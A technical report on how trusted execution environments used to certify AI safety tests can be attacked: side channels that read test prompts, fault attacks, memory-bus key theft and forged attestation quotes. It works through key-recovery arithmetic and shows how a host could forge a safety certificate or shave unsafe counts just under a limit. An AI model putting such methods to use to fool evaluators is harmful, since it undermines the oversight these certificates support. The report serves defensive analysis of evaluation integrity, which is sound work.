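The host manages memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. If the host withdraws both pages, the program stops as soon as it needs one of them, and the processor reports to the host which page to restore. The host can't read the page, but it can infer *b* from which page was needed. The sequence A, B, B, A, B means that the first and fourth answers were unsafe. After 500 answers, the host has every verdict, although the certificate would reveal only the total.

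The leak comes from the branch. The program could instead calculate

count ← count + *b*

for every answer, which runs the same code and uses the same memory whatever *b* is. Programmers call this constant-time code.

TDX prevents the host from accessing the tables that assign memory pages. Hornetz and colleagues found that the host can still have Intel's TDX module block a page, a function intended for tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another computer. The host then gets the same notification as before.

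Caches reveal finer detail because they store data in 64-byte lines, so an attacker can distinguish 64 positions within a page. On one Intel processor, the host's attempt to read a protected line took about 350 clock cycles if the enclave had not used the line, and over 150 more if it had. Performance counters, which record events inside the processor, gave a cleaner signal than timing. In a benchmark on an old encryption program known to leak, an attack using the counters took a twentieth as many measurements as one using a clock, and it recovered part of the key every time.

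The host can also interrupt an enclave after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth showed that a host could single-step TDX and count instructions. Counting can expose *b* even if both branches are in the same page, as long as one is longer. Intel stopped the known attacks by strengthening its protection in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *TDXploit* then exploited a flaw in the new protection to single-step programs with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than without the protection.

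The module can also contain ordinary programming errors. Google notes in a review of TDX 1.5 that earlier reviews with Intel and by Microsoft found several vulnerabilities in TDX.

### Reading the test questions

Hornetz and colleagues used page and cache access patterns to read prompts from a language model running inside TDX. Before a model processes a prompt, its tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table in memory. The location it reads depends on the piece of text, so the sequence of memory accesses reveals the prompt. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights.

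The researchers tried this on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, with 500 one-sentence questions that the victim processed only once each. They used another language model to tidy up the recovered text.

| Model | Average similarity to the original | Exact recoveries | Tokenizing time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 91.5% | 287 of 500 | 62 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 94.2% | 316 of 500 | 346 ms |

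A confidential GPU would not prevent this, because tokenizing normally happens on the CPU. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, among others.

In a safety test run in the developer's data centre, the attack could expose the assessor's secret questions. The researchers first spent about six hours sending some 4,000 prompts of their own to locate the table in memory. A host could not do this with an enclave that accepts only the assessor's questions, runs one test and shuts down. The researchers also describe methods that need fewer prompts, so a short-lived enclave makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

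*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no prompts from the attacker. Some programs save work by skipping neurons (small calculating units in the model) that contribute nothing to the current word, and which neurons they skip depends on the text. The researchers watched 100 neurons in the first layer of a model running in TDX without a GPU, at most 0.028% of the neurons of this type. They recovered both prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

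This attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights. Getting one is a serious obstacle for a cloud company hosting a secret model, but a developer hosting its own test already has the weights. The assessor can remove this leak by requiring the program to calculate every neuron. Jo and colleagues also mention an earlier attack on the table that converts tokens into numbers, and assume that the victim has already fixed that leak. At least three parts of a language model's software can therefore leak the same text, so fixing only the tokenizer is not enough.

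There is less evidence about GPUs. *PAGE404* (2026) examined Nvidia's GH200, a combined processor and GPU, when several customers share it in separate partitions. By watching how data moved between the processor's memory and the GPU's, one customer could identify another's type of work with roughly 90% accuracy or better and estimate the number of tokens a language model had processed with an average error of 4.6. Partitioning is a different feature from the confidential mode that protects a safety test, so the result is more a warning about shared GPUs than a break of that mode. The length of an answer can still reveal something about its content, since a refusal is often much shorter than a set of dangerous instructions.

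### Stealing weights and keys

Some attacks exploit speculative execution to recover the data itself, not just a pattern of use. In speculative execution, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but may leave traces of it in a cache or an internal buffer. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two such attacks on Intel's SGX in its timeline of TEE vulnerabilities: Foreshadow (2018), which could read arbitrary memory in SGX enclaves, and Downfall (2023).

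Encrypted memory can also leak data through repetition. On earlier AMD systems, the same value at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, which the host could read. If the verdict *b* were stored at a fixed address, the host would see only two ciphertexts and could track changes between them. HyperTheft (2024) used such patterns to extract model weights, according to Unmitigated Risk. The AMD primer states that newer hardware has closed this channel.

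In attested key release, the host already stores the encrypted model, and the enclave holds the 32-byte key that decrypts it. An attacker who obtains this key through a side channel can therefore decrypt the whole model without having to extract billions of weights one by one. A leak of the assessor's key would likewise expose the whole test. The enclave should erase both keys as soon as it has decrypted the files.

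### Changing the result

Side channels let a host observe an enclave, but a fault attack makes the enclave calculate incorrectly. Plundervolt (2019) did this to SGX by lowering the processor's voltage, which can cause errors in operations such as multiplication. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later types of attack. CacheWarp makes an SEV-SNP virtual machine lose recent changes to its memory and continue with old values. AMD issued a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) for its Zen 3 generation and fixed the problem in Zen 4. Attacks such as Heckler, which also have fixes, inject unexpected interrupts that divert a program or corrupt its values.

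A single lost write could falsify a safety score. Suppose the checker has counted 12 unsafe answers, finds another and writes 13. If the host makes the enclave lose that write, the stored count stays at 12, and the certificate will show one unsafe answer too few.

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, StackWarp, exploits an undocumented setting in AMD processors that is shared by the two threads each core can run at once (simultaneous multithreading, or SMT). The host can change this setting from one thread to shift the stack pointer of a protected virtual machine running on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary values and the address to return to after a subroutine, so the program then reads the wrong value or continues in the wrong place. On fully patched Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the researchers bypassed password checks and ran their own code with full control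 of the virtual machine.

They did not attack a safety test, but an attacker with that much control could read the questions, rewrite the score and request a genuine attestation report for the false record, and the measurement in that report would still match the expected value.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp's severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer one, whereas Zhang and colleagues say the attack fully breaks SEV-SNP's integrity. They differ partly because the scale lowers the score of any attack that requires administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server, but a TEE is supposed to protect against the administrator, so the researchers' judgement is the better guide for a safety certificate.

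#### One faulty signature

Zhang and colleagues also used StackWarp to recover a 2,048-bit private key for RSA, a common signature method, from a single miscalculated signature. Many RSA programs save time by calculating a signature in two halves, one for each of two secret prime numbers, and then combining them.

A toy example shows why an error in one half is fatal. Let the secret primes be 5 and 11, so that the public key contains their product, 55, and let the public exponent be 3. The correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Now suppose a fault corrupts only the half that belongs to 11, and the program outputs 8. Anyone can calculate

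8³ − 2 = 510, and gcd(510, 55) = 5,

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The result is one of the secret primes, and the private key follows from it. The program can protect itself by verifying every signature before releasing it.

An enclave that signs results with an attested RSA key could lose the key this way. CACTEE, Akkus and Rimac's certification system, keeps its signing key in an SGX enclave, which StackWarp does not affect, but it runs the tests in a confidential virtual machine. If that machine ran on a vulnerable AMD processor, the host could alter a score before the controller signed it.

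#### The chip's own key

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to obtain the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Milan was the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD's version-dependent keys rely on a chain of hashes. The chip starts with a root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and calculates

*s*₂₅₄ = H(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = H(*s*₂₅₄), and so on.

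Firmware with version number 5 receives *s*₅. It can calculate *s*₄ and *s*₃ but cannot reverse the hash to find *s*₆.

Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, using a firmware flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without publishing technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses, the permanent memory that holds the chip's secrets, against reading but not properly against writing. This let them recover the root seed and, from it, the keys for every version. The attack requires replacing the machine's firmware, which a host can do through its normal management tools without opening the case.

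A host with this seed can sign a report with any measurement, firmware version and score, and needs no enclave. Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help, because the host can claim the latest one. A list of approved machines does not help either if the host's own Milan server is on it. The researchers told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026 and have published their code. A relying party with reason to distrust the host should therefore not accept certificates from Milan processors. The paper does not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

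### What a relying party could notice

| What happens | Effect on certificates | Could a relying party notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The host reads the questions | The current score is accurate, but a developer that trains on the questions will get misleading scores later | Not from the certificate, though a new set of questions might expose it |
| The host copies the weights | None | No, unless the stolen model turns up elsewhere |
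| The host alters the score during the run | A false score with a valid signature and matching hashes | Only by repeating the test on other hardware |
| Someone steals an enclave's signing key | False results under a genuine attestation report | Perhaps, if results appear in the log for runs that nobody registered |
| Someone steals the chip's attestation key | False reports with any measurement | Perhaps, by repeating the test or rejecting chips with known flaws |

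Theft of test questions or model weights mainly hurts their owner, but a stolen key undermines every result that depends on it. A developer that hosts its own test already has the weights, so the assessor should worry most about the questions, the score and the keys.

Repeating a test reveals large falsifications better than small ones. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 2.4%, or 12 in 500, and the host reports 2 in 500. Only about one in 2,000 honest runs would give a count that low, so a repeat would probably raise suspicion. But if a regulator sets the limit at 2%, a dishonest host can pass by reporting 9. Nearly a quarter of honest runs would give 9 or fewer, and a second result of 12 or 13 would look like normal variation. The assessor would need a much larger sample or a run that can be repeated exactly to expose the host.

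### Which defences are worth their cost

Intel replied to Hornetz and colleagues in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. This is a reasonable demand for a small encryption library, but it is much harder to meet for the many components that serve a language model. Most developers of those components never expected the computer's owner to be the attacker.

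Hornetz and colleagues tried this approach on the tokenizer by replacing its table with a data-oblivious one, whose memory access patterns are indistinguishable whatever it looks up. Each token took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, a test with 50,000 tokens of questions would take half a second longer.

The new table's entries have a fixed size. Smaller entries save memory but exclude long tokens. In a large collection of Wikipedia text, the table would miss 0.045% of the tokens with 16-byte entries and about 10% with 8-byte entries. The result certificate should therefore identify the modified tokenizer.

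Padding hides the length of answers by making them all appear equally long. If answers average 200 tokens and the limit is 400, generating the padding with the model roughly doubles the computation. That would be too much for most commercial services, but it is acceptable for a safety test that runs once.

Hardware can remove some channels entirely. Shen and Qin note that AMD processors after Milan have ciphertext hiding, which stops the host from reading encrypted memory. TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read protected memory. On older AMD chips, software in the virtual machine can protect against ciphertext attacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but someone has to write and check that software.

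A dedicated machine stops other customers from sharing its caches and GPU. It does little to protect against the host, whose software still controls the machine. Switching off SMT blocks StackWarp. Another attack, PortPrint, recognises programs by how they use the processor's execution units, and according to Unmitigated Risk it works even without SMT.

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest using a monitor inside the virtual machine to detect unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. It could stop a test before the host had read many questions. However, Jo and colleagues reduced the disturbance caused by their attack to avoid detection, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody was watching the test.

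### Vulnerable machines that stay trusted

A vendor's update protects a relying party only if the verifier rejects machines without it. AMD's bulletin lists the minimum microcode versions that a verifier can require to exclude StackWarp. For StackWarp, the process took almost a year:

- 24 March 2025: the researchers report the flaw to AMD.
- 14 July 2025: AMD releases microcode updates for its affected server processors.
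- 15 January 2026: AMD and the researchers publish the flaw.
- 27 February 2026: AMD adds the minimum versions for attestation to its bulletin.

AMD also released the fix in complete firmware packages, which computer makers then had to adapt for their own products. The package for Milan came out in September 2025 and the one for Genoa in December. A certificate from May 2025 could therefore pass every check even though AMD already knew about the flaw and had no update to offer. Verifiers that followed only the public bulletin had to wait six weeks after its publication for the version numbers.

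SGX had a similar problem. According to Unmitigated Risk's summary, SGX.Fail, a 2022 investigation, found that vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status in attestation for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. During that time, a relying party that followed the vendor's verdict could still accept a machine with a published vulnerability.

Verifiers have a reason to delay rejecting old versions, because rejecting them on the day an update appears also shuts out honest operators whose computer makers have not delivered it yet. This is a much smaller problem for a safety assessment, because the assessor can postpone the test until the machine is up to date. Unmitigated Risk adds that operators come under pressure to switch off protections that slow their machines, including those against Downfall, so the verifier should check the settings as well as the version.

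### Guarantees that leave side channels out

The formal proof for PAL\*M, the system for certifying operations on large models, assumes secure hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that side channels can leak keys but treat defences against side-channel attacks as a separate subject. The proof therefore does not cover a host that can steal the signing key or make the hardware miscalculate.

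For CACTEE, Akkus and Rimac assume that the TEE's guarantees hold and that the platform's software is up to date. They also assume that the model's owner does not collude with the company running the certification service, and argue that collusion would achieve nothing without an attack on the TEE. When a developer certifies its own model in its own data centre, it is both owner and operator, so there is no separate party whose honesty could limit the damage from such an attack.

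*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes attested computing as a remedy for research fraud. It argues that the known flaws should not prevent this use, because faking a valid proof through a weakness in TDX or SEV-SNP takes cutting-edge expertise in hardware security. That is probably enough to deter a researcher who wants a better result in a journal article. But a leading AI developer can hire the experts, may have far more money at stake, and can start from the code published by Zhang and colleagues and by Shen and Qin.

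An analysis can reasonably leave out side channels when the test runs on an updated machine in a cloud that neither side controls, because the cloud company has little to gain from a false score and much to lose if someone discovers it. When the test runs in the developer's own data centre, leaving them out ignores the most likely attacker, the developer. A certificate from there deserves less weight unless the assessor chose the processor model, required current firmware and repeated at least part of the test elsewhere.

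## Physical attacks and forged attestations

Up-to-date firmware does not protect against a host who opens the server and attaches a device to its memory. In 2025, researchers did this with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and obtained the secret keys used to sign Intel's attestation reports. With such a key, a developer could issue a valid certificate of results for a safety test that never took place.

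### Why server memory became easier to attack

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. The data travels along the memory bus, a set of connections on the motherboard that anyone with access to the machine can tap. TEEs therefore encrypt the data before it leaves the processor, but Intel weakened this encryption when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. In simplified form, the two versions are

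PC: ciphertext = Enc(*K*, address, counter, data),

server: ciphertext = Enc(*K*, address, data),

where *K* is a key inside the processor and the counter changes with every write. Suppose a safety checker writes the number 12 to the same address twice. On the PC version, the two ciphertexts look unrelated. On the server version they are identical, so an observer knows that the same value has returned. Once the observer has worked out what a ciphertext stands for, they can recognise it every time.

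The counter also protected against replay. If someone put an old ciphertext back into memory, the processor would detect that its counter was out of date. Server processors instead accept the old ciphertext and decrypt it to the old value.

Intel gave this up to gain capacity, because counters take up memory, need protection themselves and slow every access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that the change was meant to raise the memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Even the compressed 4-gigabyte Llama from the opening case would not have fitted within the old limit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance.

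AMD and Arm made similar choices. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the encryption in each technology guarantees.

| Technology | Hides data | Detects altered data | Detects old data put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX on PCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intel SGX on servers | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

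The "yes" in the second column is generous to the four server technologies, since repeated ciphertexts reveal repeated data.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already tapped a memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They observed the unencrypted addresses to learn which parts of memory an enclave was using. The equipment supposedly cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated.

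### Two addresses for one place in memory

Every memory module has a small chip that records the module's capacity. In the BadRAM attack, De Meulemeester and colleagues altered this record so that the processor treated the module as larger than it was. The extra addresses then pointed to the same storage cells as some of the real ones. The processor blocks the host from an enclave's own addresses but not from these duplicates, called aliases.

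The host can use an alias to copy an enclave's ciphertext and put it back later without decrypting it. If such memory holds the measurement of an approved virtual machine, the host can save that ciphertext and later write it over the measurement of an altered machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues used aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation. The Cloud Security Alliance names AMD's EPYC 7003 processors as the ones affected.

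AMD responded in December 2024 with a check that looks for aliases when the machine starts. Researchers from Leuven and Birmingham, including some of the BadRAM team, then showed with an attack called Battering RAM that a host could create aliases after the check. They placed an interposer between the memory module and the motherboard that behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses afterwards. According to Intel, this gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that SEV-SNP virtual machines could lose both confidentiality and integrity. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

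### How one leaked number gives away a signing key

WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use an interposer that only records traffic. Both attacks target a number that the processor uses once and then discards.

Intel's attestation keys use a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message with the hash *h*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a public value *r* from it, and computes

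*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r*·*x*) mod *n*,

where *x* is the private signing key and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. An outsider knows everything in this equation except *k* and *x*, and one equation is not enough to find two unknowns. But anyone who learns *k* can rearrange it:

*x* = *r*⁻¹(*s*·*k* − *h*) mod *n*.

A toy example uses the values *n* = 23, *x* = 7, *k* = 5, *h* = 4 and *r* = 9. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The signature is therefore *s* = 14 × (4 + 63) mod 23 = 18. An attacker who has learned that *k* = 5 calculates 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17. Multiplying this by 18, the inverse of 9, gives 306, which leaves a remainder of 7, the private key *x*. Real keys are 256 bits long, but the calculation is the same and takes an instant.

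Deterministic encryption lets an attacker recover *k* piece by piece. To save time, the signing program first calculates a table of intermediate results, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry that matches each group. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry as the program fills the table, and sees the same ciphertext again when the program uses that entry. With a table of 16 entries, each match reveals 4 bits, so 64 matches reveal all 256 bits of *k*. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack because it hides which addresses the program uses, while the attacker recognises the values by their ciphertexts.

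Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to obtain an Intel key. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, as any host does. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed for TEE.fail at three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts it at about 15 minutes, and up to 45 for WireTap. A developer who owns the machine would have enough time for either attack.

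The table compares the four attacks. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Target and memory | Cost | Access | What the attacker gained | Did updates help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP; DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | False attestation | Yes, AMD added a start-up check |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP; DDR4 | About $50 | Interposer on the motherboard | Access to protected memory | No, it evades the check |
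| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Xeon; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Interposer on the motherboard | SGX attestation key | No, forged QUOTEs passed Intel's verification software |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer on the motherboard | The key that certifies Intel's attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | No, the Intel machine had the highest status, "UpToDate" |

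Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks require neither software bugs nor exotic laboratories. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could build their interposer from second-hand parts.

### A certificate for a test that never ran

In Intel's normal procedure, the quoting enclave signs a QUOTE with an attestation key, and a higher key, unique to the platform, certifies that attestation key. TEE.fail extracts the higher key. Anyone who holds it can create an attestation key on any computer, certify it as genuine and sign any QUOTE. SGX and TDX both depend on this key. The Ritual engineer reports that Chuang and colleagues' forged TDX QUOTE verified as "UpToDate" even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

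A forger can produce a safety certificate that passes every check in the earlier table. In the invented certificate described earlier, the approved model had the hash 7c1e… and the checker had the measurement 91f3…. The forger copies both into a record, enters "2 unsafe answers in 500", hashes the record and puts the hash into the free field of a forged QUOTE. This requires no enclave, questions or model. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the forger can sign a new QUOTE for each nonce a verifier sends. Rebuilding the checker from source doesn't reveal the forgery either, because an auditor who does so will get the same measurement, 91f3….

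An attacker who can forge a quote can also defeat GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them run a language-model chat interface and a data-analysis tool without TEE protection while both passed Nvidia's attestation. They didn't have to break Nvidia's chip, because software in the virtual machine is supposed to confirm that the GPU belongs to that machine, and an attacker with a forged quote can claim that the right software is running when it isn't. Including the GPU's report in the final evidence, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do in PAL\*M, lets a verifier see which GPU signed the report but does not show that this GPU ran the test.

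Most of the systems in the preceding sections depend on Intel's keys. Laminator runs in SGX, CACTEE runs its controller in SGX, and PAL\*M and Double Blind Evals use TDX. Nobody has published an attack on a safety certificate. The researchers demonstrated their attacks mostly on blockchain services, some of them test versions, but those services rely on attestation in the same way as safety certificates do.

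AMD fared somewhat better against TEE.fail, although the ciphertext hiding in its newest processors does not cover the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a cryptography library, running in a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. These keys belonged to software inside the virtual machine, and the poster reports no theft of the chip's own attestation key. On such a machine, certificates with direct binding would therefore be harder to forge than those signed with an attested key. Direct binding gives no such advantage on the older Milan processors, because Shen and Qin extracted the chip's key using only software.

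#### Stealing the questions and the weights

An attacker on the memory bus can also take secrets directly. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps the contents of its contracts private, stored one master key in the enclaves of all its participants. Without forging an attestation, Chuang and colleagues extracted one participant's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key, so compromising one machine exposed the whole network.

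In attested key release, the equivalent target is *sk*_E, the enclave's private key, which would give the host both the model and the questions.

### What the chip makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD intends to mitigate these attacks. Intel states that its server memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against replay, and that it made this clear in 2021. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

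The vendors can fairly say that they never promised to stop physical attacks. An ordinary cloud customer wants protection from other customers, intruders and a curious administrator working remotely, and relies on the cloud company to secure the machines physically. The vendors' threat model therefore assumes that whoever has physical control of the machine is honest. That assumption is unsafe when a developer certifies its own model on its own servers, because the developer under assessment also controls the hardware.

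The vendors' decision also affects verifiers. After StackWarp, the software attack on AMD processors, a verifier could require a minimum microcode version. No version fixes TEE.fail, and an attacked machine keeps the status "UpToDate". That status means only that the host has installed every available update, so a relying party would be wrong to read it as "safe".

Intel offers one partial technical defence, a mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. These checks make aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM harder, but they would not detect TEE.fail, because its interposer only reads memory traffic and doesn't alter it.

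### Who holds the machine

Physical attacks are easiest for a developer that runs the test in its own data centre, because it has unlimited access to the servers, can hire specialists and can practise on spare machines. It may not need to touch the servers that supposedly ran the test. If the relying party accepts any genuine Intel chip, as WhatsApp once accepted any genuine AMD chip, the developer can extract a key from a server kept elsewhere and use it to forge the attestation. Guards and cameras at the data centre would not prevent this.

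Servers in a third-party cloud are much harder to attack physically than servers in a developer's own building. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and leave with the data, and several employees would probably have to know. Bribing those employees to get a better safety score would be riskier for a developer than tampering with its own servers.

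This protection works only if the certificate shows that the test ran in that cloud. The same engineer found that attestations from Google's ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines include no Google signature confirming the machine's location. Google publishes its start-up firmware, so someone can run it on a private server and produce a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a remedy, and its more restricted Confidential Space service already supplies a statement signed by Google. Microsoft's cloud provides proof of location, but the underlying measurement covers an intermediate layer of Microsoft's software, and outsiders cannot match the running version to the published source code.

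#### Amazon's Nitro Enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues claimed that Attestable Audits resists physical attackers, and they built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves. All four attacks target Intel's or AMD's protection, so they do not directly undermine Nitro's attestation. A key stolen from an Intel chip cannot sign a Nitro report, because the certificates for those reports lead to AWS's root key. A developer also cannot buy a Nitro machine and open it, because only AWS runs them.

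Yet according to the Ritual engineer, Nitro has no memory encryption or hardware isolation comparable to Intel's and AMD's, and gives no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. This is one engineer's assessment, not AWS's own account. If it is right, an insider would not need to analyse ciphertexts, and Nitro's resistance to physical attacks comes from AWS's locked buildings and its interest in keeping customers rather than from its hardware. That is decent protection against an outside developer who wants to change a score, but none against AWS, so Nitro would be a poor basis for certifying Amazon's own models.

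#### A state behind the attacker

A government may be able to pressure the companies that everyone else has to trust. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or has the authority to certify one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without possessing the chip. A chip maker could certify a key for a processor that does not exist. She thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. She also calls extracting keys from the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state.

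The Ritual engineer goes further, suggesting that the United States could secretly compel both a cloud company and a chip maker. The engineer cites the more than 11,000 national security letters issued in 2023, which are demands for records that recipients may not reveal they have received. The engineer labels part of this argument speculative, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys. A demand for records also differs greatly from an order to certify a false chip, so the number of letters is little evidence of how likely forgery is. The threat is remote for a company's voluntary safety certificate, but in an agreement between rival states, each side would have to assume that the other's government could influence the chip makers in its own country.

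Dionna Glaze pushed for more transparent firmware at Google before she left for Apple in 2025. According to the Ritual engineer, she rejects the idea of removing the host from the parties one has to trust. In her view, the purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

### Proving where a machine stands

The chip cannot show who has access to it, so several projects add a statement from someone who knows who does. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign the identifier in each platform's quotes. A relying party can then reject reports from machines whose identifiers no known operator has signed. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP.

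An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular provider has a particular machine. This doesn't require the operator's signature, but it is slow because someone has to check each processor. A 2025 research paper, also titled *Proof of Cloud*, proposes a way to provide evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a given data centre. Its method links the processor's report to a separate security chip. The alliance has adopted this method but had not deployed it when the engineer posted. *TEE Anchor* also proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, on the grounds that better hardware is not realistic in 2026.

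Every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had its own admission controls or added them, and none said it would continue to admit machines based on attestation alone.

The value of an endorsement for a safety certificate depends on who gives it. If a cloud company with no stake in the result vouches for the machine, the developer can no longer forge an attestation with a key extracted from a chip it keeps elsewhere. A developer's endorsement of its own machine confirms that the party with a motive to attack the server had control of it. A list of approved processors has the same limit if it includes the host's own machine.

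### Guards, seals and better chips

An assessor could instead supervise the machine, either in the developer's building or at a neutral site. Watching only the test is not enough, because a host who extracted the key earlier can forge a result without being near the server that day, and BadRAM required access to a memory module only once. Supervision has to begin before the host receives the hardware or, failing that, with a change of keys. The Ritual engineer says that resetting SGX to its factory state gives the platform a new identifier and invalidates earlier endorsements. To make forgeries under the old identity fail, an assessor could inspect the server, watch the reset, endorse the new identifier and withdraw the endorsement after the test.

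Tamper-evident enclosures could reduce the hours that guards are needed. A sealed case with sensors shows whether anyone has opened it, and a more ambitious design erases the keys when someone does. The case would have to cover the processor, the memory and the links to the GPUs, while still allowing cooling and repairs. Someone would also have to inspect the seal to learn that it was broken, and a developer could blame the break on maintenance. Seals seem practical for a single test on one rented server, but in a building with thousands of servers and failing parts, inspectors would spend much of their time on false alarms.

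#### New memory protection

The lasting remedy for the memory attacks is encryption that produces different ciphertext with every write and detects old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong cryptography for server memory. They also suggest building the memory into the processor's package, where an interposer is hard to insert, but this limits the memory's size and prevents its replacement.

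*SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that help protect the data. At start-up, the processor checks each module's identity and agrees on a secret key with it. The two then exchange encrypted authentication codes, so an interposer cannot alter or replay data unnoticed. The module's maker or a third party has to certify its identity, so relying parties must trust another company. Authentication does not stop an attacker who only reads the traffic, which would still require encryption whose output varies even when the data repeats. Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, so an assessor planning a test now has to work with vulnerable hardware.

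#### Open chip designs

Outsiders cannot inspect how Intel, AMD and Nvidia build their TEEs. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, three projects that publish designs for security chips. Open designs make it easier to find errors or back doors, and some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, a buyer still can't easily tell whether the factory followed the published design.

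A related idea is to replace the secret numbers that manufacturers burn into chips with physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny variations in the silicon. The manufacturer then doesn't need to generate and store the key. The Ritual engineer describes research on a signing chip of this type, in which probing the silicon tends to destroy the key. That project is due to take four years, and a complete open TEE is further off.

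An open processor design would mainly help if the parties distrust the chip maker. It would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the weakness was in a memory encryption method whose properties were public, and an open processor using the same method would leak the same keys.

### Several vendors at once

Schnabl and colleagues suggested repeating an audit on TEEs from different vendors, which strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy. The Ritual engineer points out that a single honest result that disagrees reveals a problem, so an attacker must corrupt every run to get a false score accepted.

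Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of breaking each of *N* independent TEEs. Then

chance of forging all the results = *p*^*N*,

chance of stealing the secret = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 10% and one machine, the chance of a successful forgery and the chance of a theft are both 10%. With three machines, the chance of forgery falls to 0.1%, while the chance of theft rises to 27%.

Real machines are not independent. TEE.fail used the same kind of interposer to observe Intel and AMD systems, so a developer who owns both can attack both. The runs therefore need different operators as well as different chips. If every machine uses an Nvidia GPU, a flaw in Nvidia's products could affect all of them. A small falsification can still pass for random variation between runs.

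Secure multi-party computation could keep the secret divided between operators, but Rajore and colleagues' measurements show that it is far too slow for large models. Giving each machine different questions from the same pool needs less computation. A leak from one machine then exposes only part of the test, but every machine still holds the complete weights.

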